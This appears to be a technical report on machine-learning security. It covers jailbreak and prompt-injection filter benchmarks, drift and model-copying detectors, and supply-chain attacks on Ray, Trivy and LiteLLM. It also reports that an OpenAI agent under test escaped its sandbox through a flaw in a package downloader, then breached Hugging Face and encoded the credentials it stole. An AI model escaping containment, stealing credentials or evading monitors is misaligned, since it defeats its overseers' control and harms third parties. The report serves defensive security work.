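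In its safety framework, NVIDIA calls garak a "highest-priority assessment" before release and claims that it covers far more scenarios than manual testing could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 0 per cent for open-ended testing by outsiders, a criterion that does not measure garak's quality as a scanner. The assessors accepted that garak collects known kinds of attack, but wanted qualified experts to look for risks that nobody had considered.

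Brokman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a scanner could claim to cover a category only if its judge reached a minimum accuracy there. With a minimum of 80 per cent, garak's default judge for malware requests would have fallen far short in the 2026 test, even though garak has many prompts for that category.

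## Monitoring models in use

Scans before release can only use attacks that somebody thought of in advance. Once a model is in service, a company can also examine what people actually send it. Four kinds of monitor do this:

- Drift detectors read statistics on large batches of requests.
- Adversarial-input detectors read one input at a time, looking for signs that someone has altered it to fool a classifier.
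- Query-pattern detectors read the series of requests from one customer, looking for signs of an attempt to copy the model.
- Input and output filters read each request to a language model and each reply.

### Drift detectors

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference, such as data from a month when the model worked well. Evidently AI's *Data drift algorithm* describes a column-by-column comparison of the model's inputs, its predictions or the correct answers. Seldon's *Alibi Detect* describes a library that also handles text, images and time series. According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, the library has been free only for non-production use since January 2024, so a company generally needs a different licence to monitor a live model.

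A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI). NannyML's *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the maker of another monitoring tool, says it is popular in finance, especially for credit scoring. The user divides a variable's values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of the reference data in bin j and Pⱼ is the share of the recent data. The index is 0 if nothing has changed. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means very little change and a value above 0.2 a significant one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a similar rule with an upper level of 0.25.

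Suppose the mail provider sorts messages into ten bins by how much sales language they contain, and each bin holds 10 per cent of the reference messages. An attacker then starts sending messages with a backdoor trigger. They make up one message in 10,000 and all fall in the same bin, while the other traffic stays the same. That bin's share rises to 10.009 per cent, and each of the other nine falls to 9.999 per cent. The index is

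(0.00009 × 0.0009) + 9 × (0.00001 × 0.0001) = 0.00000009

or about 0.0000001, a million times below the lower alert level. To push the index to 0.1, about one message in eight would have to carry the trigger.

A much lower alert level wouldn't help, because the index also varies by chance. With 10,000 recent messages in ten bins, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.0009 on average, which is 10,000 times the attacker's effect. With 100 messages, the index would exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time even if nothing had changed. According to the 2023 review, the right alert level depends on the sample size and the number of bins, so a fixed level of 0.1 or 0.2 is only a rough guide.

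Users choose the alert levels. Examples in Evidently AI's documentation include an index of 0.3 for a single column and a setting that reports dataset drift only when more than 70 per cent of columns have drifted. These levels may be sensible for deciding when to retrain a model, but an attacker who changes only one column would not trigger the dataset alert, however large the change.

Drift detectors can reveal attacks that change much of the traffic or many of the answers. If an intruder replaced the spam filter with a version that labels 25 per cent of messages as spam instead of 50 per cent, the index for the filter's answers would be 0.27. If the incoming mail had not changed, staff would have good reason to check the model file. But the index can't distinguish an attack from a holiday sale or a broken data feed, and a low value is almost no evidence that nobody is using a backdoor.

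### Detectors of adversarial inputs

An adversarial-input detector checks each input separately, so a rare attack isn't hidden by averaging. It might be a second classifier trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones, or a statistical test of how the main model responds to an input.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these methods, proposed in seven papers over the previous year, and defeated them all. Many worked poorly even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. To defeat the rest, they designed a loss function for each detector and used it to search for inputs that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would accept as normal. They concluded that adversarial examples don't inherently have the properties people had attributed to them.

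Since then, testing has improved more than defences, as the failures in the section on adversarial-testing libraries show. Alibi Detect still offers adversarial-input detection. It may catch someone running a standard attack from a library, but a company shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who has studied the detector.

### Detectors of model copying

To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs and trains an imitation on the answers. Each query may look harmless, so a detector has to compare a customer's queries with one another. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test based on the distances between queries, measured for images as the straight-line distance between pixel values. Distances between random points in a limited space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the researchers expected the distances between ordinary customers' queries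 to be distributed similarly. An attacker often makes new queries by altering old ones by a fixed amount, which produces too many distances of the same size for a normal distribution.

PRADA works through one customer's queries in order:

1. It finds the closest stored query that the model put in the same class, and records the distance.
2. It stores the new query for later comparisons only if that distance is large enough, which saves memory.
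3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it leaves out any that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. It calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 for a normal distribution and lower for other shapes.
5. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold that the defender has chosen.

According to the paper's abstract, PRADA can "detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives". This claim covers only earlier attacks, and one of the researchers' own new attacks was harder to detect. On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks they tried, two of them within 130 queries, without a false alarm. On a model that recognises road signs, they had to lower the threshold to 0.87 to avoid false alarms, and PRADA then missed one of four attacks.

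Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught the fourth attack after 440 queries. It also caused false alarms in 0.1 per cent of batches of 50 harmless queries, or about one alarm per 50,000 queries. That rate excludes a test that simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The higher threshold produced many false alarms in that test because the pictures were so similar. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every use.

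They also found that an attacker could hide the pattern by adding dummy queries, which required 4 to 11 times as many queries in total, depending on the attack. If customers pay for each query, that makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it. PRADA also analyzes each customer's queries separately, so an attacker could spread them across many accounts, leaving it fewer queries to analyze in each.

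Later attacks cause more serious problems for PRADA. KnockoffNets, for example, copies a model using ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection, and *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting that kind of copying. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 artificial images in a test and responded too slowly for practical use. *D-ADD* proposes a rival defence and *ES Attack* a new attack, so PRADA's failure strengthens the case for both, but their explanations are plausible. PRADA looks for a by-product of certain copying methods, and other methods don't produce it.

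Giving customers less detailed answers may not do much to stop them copying the model either. In *ES Attack*, rounding the model's confidence scores lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 80.8 to 80.3 per cent.

PRADA is also hard to apply to a chatbot. It requires a meaningful measure of distance between inputs, which is harder to define for text than for images. It also groups queries by the class the model assigns, but a chatbot produces free text rather than a class.

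### Filters for harmful requests and replies

A filter usually scores each piece of text and blocks it if the score is above a threshold, so an error rate means little without the threshold and the test set.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the filters built into three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing protection. It finished the test before 10 March 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection, all of which had previously worked on a model.

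| Platform | Jailbreaks missed by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 131 harmless prompts, 125 more than Platform 2. Of those 131, 95 were mathematics questions. Output filters caught at most two harmful replies on any platform, but they had fewer to catch because the language model itself often refused the jailbreaks that got past the input filter.

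Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells filters, tested 33 named systems in *BELLS-O*. Their main test of requests used 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, and for replies they used 1,000 harmful examples and 300 harmless ones. The results include gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they simply asked whether the text was harmful.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
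|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 5.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 25.9% | 2.3% | 30.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.6% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 81.7% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3Guard can label text safe, "controversial" or harmful, and strict mode counts "controversial" as harmful. If the researchers had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have missed 17.7 per cent of harmful requests instead of 5.1 per cent.

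The false positive rates are low partly because the researchers deliberately left borderline prompts out of the test. Two versions of another filter, PolyGuard, flagged only 0.3 per cent of the harmless requests in BELLS-O. In *TRACE* (2026), a different test of 18 filters, PolyGuard-8B flagged 9.1 per cent of safe prompts and missed 9.6 per cent of unsafe ones. Even without borderline prompts, a filter with zero false positives out of 300 could have a true rate of about 1 per cent.

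Lakera Guard caught 95.3 per cent of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9 per cent of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues labelled these requests harmless because their test was for harmful intent. A company that wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, might consider many of those alarms correct.

Makers often report a single accuracy figure that combines missed attacks with false positives. AIShield, for example, reports that its Guardian filter was 86.6 per cent accurate on one test set and 94.3 per cent on another. Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of prompts that are attacks. If 90 per cent of a test set were attacks, a filter that blocked everything would be 90 per cent accurate. A buyer would need Guardian's miss rate and false positive rate separately to compare it with the filters in the table.

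### Filters for prompt injection

Some filters look for prompt injection in emails, web pages and other material that a language model reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel and banking. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and Liu added attacks to its product names. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and programming advice.

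Liu first ran the filters on harmless AgentDojo data at their default threshold of 0.5. He then set each filter's threshold to flag 1 per cent of the harmless items in each benchmark, and counted the attacks the filter missed.

| Filter | Harmless items flagged at 0.5 (AgentDojo) | Tasks stopped at 0.5 (AgentDojo) | Attacks missed, AgentDojo | Attacks missed, τ-bench | Attacks missed, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
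| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 99.5% | 89.9% | 99.3% |

The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of items flagged because the assistant reads an average of 3.5 items per task, and one false alarm stops the whole task. PIGuard gave its highest suspicion score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

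PIGuard missed 5 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA and 98 per cent of those in AgentDojo. In BELLS-O, which used two other public collections of prompt injections, it missed 8 per cent and flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts. A buyer who read only the BELLS-O result would greatly overestimate how well PIGuard would perform in an AI agent.

This is probably because filters work best on text in the same form as their training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, although none contained the exact attacks that Liu used for testing. PIGuard had also trained on most of the attacks Liu added to τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as product names. It caught 52 per cent of the attacks it had trained on and 56 per cent of the others, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on documents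 and tool outputs with planted instructions.

Long documents are even harder for filters to classify correctly. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 filters on legal contracts, which are full of legitimate instructions. Most filters read a contract in sections of 512 tokens, and the researchers counted a contract as flagged if any section scored above 0.5. On 510 public contracts with no planted attacks, two filters flagged every contract, ProtectAI v2 flagged 43 per cent and PIGuard flagged 12 per cent. Splitting a document makes a false alarm more likely because each section is another chance for one. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of sections at random, it would flag 18 per cent of 20-section contracts.

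The surrounding text can also hide an attack. ProtectAI v1 recognised three of four openly worded attacks when tested on them alone, but flagged only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained them. With thresholds set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the best filter caught 31.5 per cent of the attacks in the public contracts. Five simple text-matching rules caught 22.2 per cent without flagging any of the clean contracts.

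Heimann and colleagues, who work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, had much better results with general-purpose language models. They used a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read every contract and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, to check whatever Haiku flagged. On their own collection, the combination caught 90 per cent of attacks and flagged none of the 683 clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. The team wrote both the attacks and the models' instructions, so the approach needs testing on attacks written by other people.

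All these miss rates are for fixed attacks. Liu cites 2025 research by Nasr and others showing that such defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### What an investigator needs after an alarm

An alarm is only the start of an investigation. To work out what happened, an investigator needs a record of each request that includes:

- the full input and the model's reply, along with any tools an AI agent used and what they returned
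- the time and the customer's account
- the hash or version of the model, its chat template and the monitor
- the monitor's score, the threshold, and whether the system blocked the request

The record should include requests that the monitor passed. A log of only the prompts blocked by Unit 42's Platform 1 would leave out 58 of the 123 jailbreaks, and those are the ones most likely to have done harm. Knowing what a user did after being blocked would also help. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* argues that filters built into a model provider's service may not show whether the user gave up or kept trying, and usually don't cover the other programs an agent calls. Netskope is a security vendor arguing for separate filters, but a buyer can easily check both points before signing a contract.

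Monitors keep only part of this record. A drift index is a single number and can't identify the requests behind it. The tool Evidently calculates the index from recent data, so an investigator can check individual rows if the company has saved them with the time and account. PRADA stores some of each customer's queries, about half of the 6,000 in two of its tests with harmless data. But it discards the queries closest to earlier ones, and in an attack these may be the ones the attacker generated. Filters such as PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are classifiers that return a score and store nothing, so the application that calls them has to save the request and the result.

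Complete logs also create a risk, because customers put passwords, medical details and company secrets into their messages. Unit 42 notes that some systems refuse a prompt containing a credit card number partly to keep the number out of the logs. A company can limit the risk by restricting who may read the full text and deleting it after a set period, while keeping the times, accounts and scores for longer. It has to keep the full text long enough for an investigation, since staff may discover an attack weeks after it began.

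## Protecting the pipeline's own software and the security tools themselves

Ordinary software runs the servers that store the training data, the model and the logs an investigator relies on. An attacker who breaks into that software can read or replace everything that model scanners and data checks protect, without knowing anything about machine learning.

Four kinds of program in a pipeline are especially attractive:

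- A notebook is a document that combines code, notes and results, and runs the code from a web browser. Data scientists often type passwords or cloud keys into one.
- An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each training run, and often stores the finished model files.
- A training cluster is a group of machines that share the work of training. Its graphics processors are expensive to rent, so an attacker can profit from them directly.
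- A model server answers customers' requests, so it usually has to accept traffic from outside.

At the mail provider, for example, a notebook might contain the password to the whole mail archive because a data scientist needed it once and never deleted it.

Notebook servers and compute clusters are designed to run whatever code their users send. If one doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can run code on it too, and the software's developers may not consider that a flaw.

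### Software designed for a trusted network

Ray, a free framework maintained by Anyscale, spreads Python programs across many machines. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* explains that Ray did not check who was using it, so its users had to keep it on an isolated network. This gap was added to the main public list of software flaws in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. The entry, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, says that a remote attacker can run any code by submitting a job. It also includes Anyscale's objection that the report is irrelevant because the documentation says Ray is not for use outside a strictly controlled network.

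Anyscale has a point, since Ray is meant to run submitted jobs, but many users did not follow the documentation. MITRE's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign against exposed Ray servers that lasted from September 2023 to March 2024 and affected education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organizations, among others. The campaign began about two months before the flaw's public entry appeared. Oligo Security gives the scale in the title of its report, *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

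According to Oligo Security, the dispute also kept most static scanning tools from reporting the flaw, because its entry was marked as disputed. A team could therefore scan its software, get a clean report and leave its cluster open to the internet. Oligo Security sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it benefits from pointing out the limits of static scanning. Its argument is still sound, because a list of installed packages can show that a company uses Ray but not whether strangers can reach the company's cluster.

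Attackers returned to the same flaw in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that took over Ray clusters and used them to attack others. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. That article also quotes Oligo Security's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. The count was a few thousand during the first campaign. Attackers probably took over far fewer servers than were exposed.

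OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), as updated in August 2026, still marks the flaw as disputed. It also notes that users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can turn on token authentication, which requires a secret code with each request. The record links to a 2026 advisory for Python packages, so some dependency scanners may now report Ray despite the dispute.

MLflow, a popular experiment tracker, has had similar trouble. CVE-2023-1177 let anyone who could reach an MLflow server read files on it. CVE-2025-11201, disclosed in October 2025, let attackers run code on the server without logging in. MLflow's developers treated these as bugs and fixed them, so a dependency scanner can flag outdated versions. Limiting who can reach the server would have reduced the risk from both flaws before anyone knew about them.

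One exposed notebook can endanger other systems. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays a report from Sysdig, a cloud-security company, about an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that began at a public Marimo notebook. The intruder found two cloud credentials on the machine and was copying data from a company database in under an hour. Sysdig believes an AI agent did everything after the initial entry. If so, a company that checks its alerts once a day would have learned of the theft long after it was over.

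### What ordinary security tools cover

Most of the protection for this software comes from tools and settings that predate MLSecOps.

| Tool or control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency scanner | Compares installed packages with a list of known flaws | The list omits the flaw, or nobody has discovered it yet |
| Secret scanner | Searches code, notebooks and logs for passwords and keys | Someone has encoded the secret so that it no longer looks like one |
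| Container isolation | Runs a task with its own files and limited permissions | The container holds a credential that works elsewhere |
| Egress limit | Permits outgoing connections only to approved addresses | An attacker can misuse an approved address |
| Login and network rules | Restrict who can reach a service | Someone leaves the service open to everyone |

Unlike the two scanners, isolation and egress limits can contain an attack nobody has seen before. A company that opens downloaded models in a container with no credentials and no internet access loses little if a loader has a flaw, as Diffusers did. But a container may need the internet to fetch packages, and a training job needs access to its data. Each exception gives an attacker another possible way out, so someone has to review the exceptions as the pipeline changes.

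MLSecOps products repackage some of these checks. Of the tools that OpenSSF lists for the pipeline's own software, Dependency-Check, Grype and Bandit are general security tools that work equally well outside machine learning. NB Defense scans notebooks for familiar problems, such as exposed credentials and vulnerable packages. Scanning notebooks is still useful because they save both code and its output, and a password may appear in either.

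MLSecOps products add more when they scan things that ordinary scanners can't interpret, such as model files and chat templates. A company that already has dependency and secret scanners should ask a vendor to run its product on one of the company's own projects and show which findings are new. The results may show that the company would be paying again for the same list of outdated packages.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

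The break-in at Hugging Face through a malicious dataset tested many of these controls at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes both flaws in its dataset processing as ways to run code. But according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one flaw exposed files and the other allowed code to run.

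The intruder in the Hugging Face breach was an AI agent. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face had detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026).

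The alarm came from a system that uses a language model to separate real warning signs from noise in security records. Hugging Face says that connecting several signals revealed the intrusion. The company said in a later account, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful ones. A rule that examined each event separately would probably have missed the pattern or raised thousands of alarms.

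Hugging Face was slower to respond to the breach than to detect it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call staff immediately. Hugging Face said it lost valuable time as a result. The agent spent about two and a half days inside the network, including a weekend.

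Hugging Face lists five changes in its first account:

- It closed the two routes through dataset processing.
- It removed the intruder's access and rebuilt the affected machines.
- It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters.
- It improved its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

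The fifth change addresses the delay, but its value depends on how the system rates alerts. If it again rates a real intrusion as minor, staff won't get a call. If it rates too many events as serious, staff will start to ignore the calls, as with the false alarms that OpenSSF warns about.

By late July, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Hugging Face had also stopped its processing containers from reaching cloud credentials and replaced shared access with narrower permissions. These changes may matter more than fixing the original flaws, because they would limit an intruder who found a new flaw. An internal service had previously used one powerful credential for several clusters, so its theft compromised all of them. Two attempts to enter the main production database failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

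The damage was fairly limited. According to the timeline quoted by Schneier, the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets, which seemed to contain material for cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security reports that the agent extracted three partial datasets. The first figure may count datasets opened and the second datasets copied. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

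Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the intrusion, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructing the attack in hours, work it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines.

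Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. This advice suits its business, which depends on openly available models, but its second reason for using one applies to anyone. The stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. A simple search for credentials would not have been enough. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that an ordinary log search found few of them because the agent had encoded most of what it stole.

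An egress limit had also failed at the start of this incident. To contain the agent, OpenAI's test environment allowed internet access only through a program for downloading packages, but the agent got out through an unknown flaw in that program.

### When a security scanner lets the attacker in

A security scanner often needs access to private code, and companies tend to run it automatically on every change. If it runs alongside the steps that publish software, it may also have access to the passwords and keys for those steps. Flaws in pickle scanners can let a malicious file through, but an attacker who controls a scanner can use all of its access.

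In March 2026 this happened to Trivy, a widely used free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in containers and other software. The attack then spread to LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many language models through one interface.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker takes a privileged token from Trivy's automated build system |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the theft and starts replacing credentials |
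| 19 March | The attacker publishes a malicious Trivy release and alters existing versions of its GitHub component |
| 22 March | The attacker regains access and two more malicious versions appear |
| 24 March | Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appear on PyPI |

The blogger Stéphane Robert, in a critical reading of Aqua Security's later report, notes that the company did not replace all the credentials the first time. Wiz, a cloud-security company, also attributes the 19 March attack to credentials left over from the earlier breach. Aqua confirmed that the attacker got back in on 22 March, after the company first tried to contain the attack. Replacing most of the stolen credentials gave little protection because the attacker needed only one that still worked.

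Many projects run Trivy through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and choose a version by its tag, a label that Trivy's owner can move to different code. Snyk reports that the attacker moved 75 of the 76 tags on Trivy's main component, while VPN Central's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets*, citing Aqua, gives 76 of 77. On either count, almost every project that relied on a tag would have received the malicious code without changing anything.

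According to Snyk, the malicious code stole secrets and then ran the real Trivy scan, so the pipeline seemed to work normally. Users would have seen the usual scan report.

Reports differ on how long users were at risk. TechNadu reports that Trivy's team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March. The news aggregator daily.dev says the main component was compromised for about 12 hours and a second one for about four. VPN Central advises anyone who used the affected components on 19 or 20 March to treat their secrets as exposed, which is the safer course.

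daily.dev also gives the best available figure for the attack's reach. Of 767 public repositories that analysts examined, 45, or 5.9 per cent, had run the malicious code, and five of those had directly exposed secrets such as cloud credentials. The figure says nothing about private repositories, where companies keep most of their valuable code. TechNadu reports that Aqua's commercial products were unaffected.

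LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy in their own security checks, and in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) they say they believe LiteLLM was compromised through Trivy. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), posted to a public security mailing list on the day of the attack, pointed to the same connection. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the campaign also affected GitHub components from Checkmarx, another security company.

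The LiteLLM attack was discovered by luck. According to Trend Micro, a bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, it might have kept stealing cloud credentials and other keys unnoticed. The maintainers say the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. But NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives 13:38 as the time they were removed from circulation, almost three hours after they appeared. The longer period is safer to use when checking old installation records.

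A dependency scanner could not have warned users at first, because no database listed the new versions as malicious. Specifying exact versions in advance would have helped. LiteLLM's official container did this for its dependencies and was unaffected. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have blocked both versions, whichever account of the timing is right, but it would delay urgent security fixes too.

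Neither of those precautions would have protected a project that chose its Trivy component by tag, since the tag belonged to an old, familiar version. The project would have needed to specify the hash of the exact code, which an attacker cannot redirect to different code. It could also have run the scanner in a separate job with read-only access and no publishing keys. A compromised scanner could still have leaked the source code but could not have released a new version of the product.

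### How attackers got in

There appears to be no public dataset that counts attacks on machine-learning systems by entry point. MITRE's ATLAS comes closest, but it includes exercises as well as real attacks. ShadowRay appears in both ATLAS and ATT&CK, so combining the two catalogues without checking for duplicates would count it twice.

Automatic collections can be even less reliable. *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the incident to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding agent. Hugging Face's account instead describes a test of hacking ability. The entry's explanation of its label even states that no harm or incident has occurred. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views, but a researcher who counted causes from such summaries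 could easily get them wrong.

A small hand count is possible. The table sorts 13 publicly reported cases by what the attacker used first, leaving out exercises by researchers.

| Entry point | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | None | 0 |
| Inputs to a model, including those it learned from | Chinese tax fraud, Tay | 2 |
| Code or instructions supplied with a model | Malicious pickle models found by ReversingLabs, fake Privacy Filter, fake Llama, five GGUF repositories | 4 |
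| A dataset that exploited the software reading it | Hugging Face | 1 |
| Ordinary software, credentials or settings | PyTorch's nightly builds, both ShadowRay campaigns, Trivy, LiteLLM, Marimo | 6 |

Ordinary software is the largest group, with six of the 13 cases, and model inputs account for two. But the two Ray campaigns are connected, as are the Trivy and LiteLLM cases. Counting each pair as one case would leave ordinary software with four of 11, the same number as code or instructions supplied with a model.

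The attacks on ordinary software also had far more known victims. Thousands of Ray servers were compromised, while JFrog found no sign of a real victim of the fake Llama.

The zero for altered weights is harder to interpret. Using a stolen password can leave a record in a log, and cryptocurrency mining slows a cluster down, but a backdoor gives no such sign. Few companies search for backdoors either, so one could go unnoticed for years. The count is a reason to fix exposed servers and stolen credentials first, but it doesn't measure how many backdoored models are already in use.
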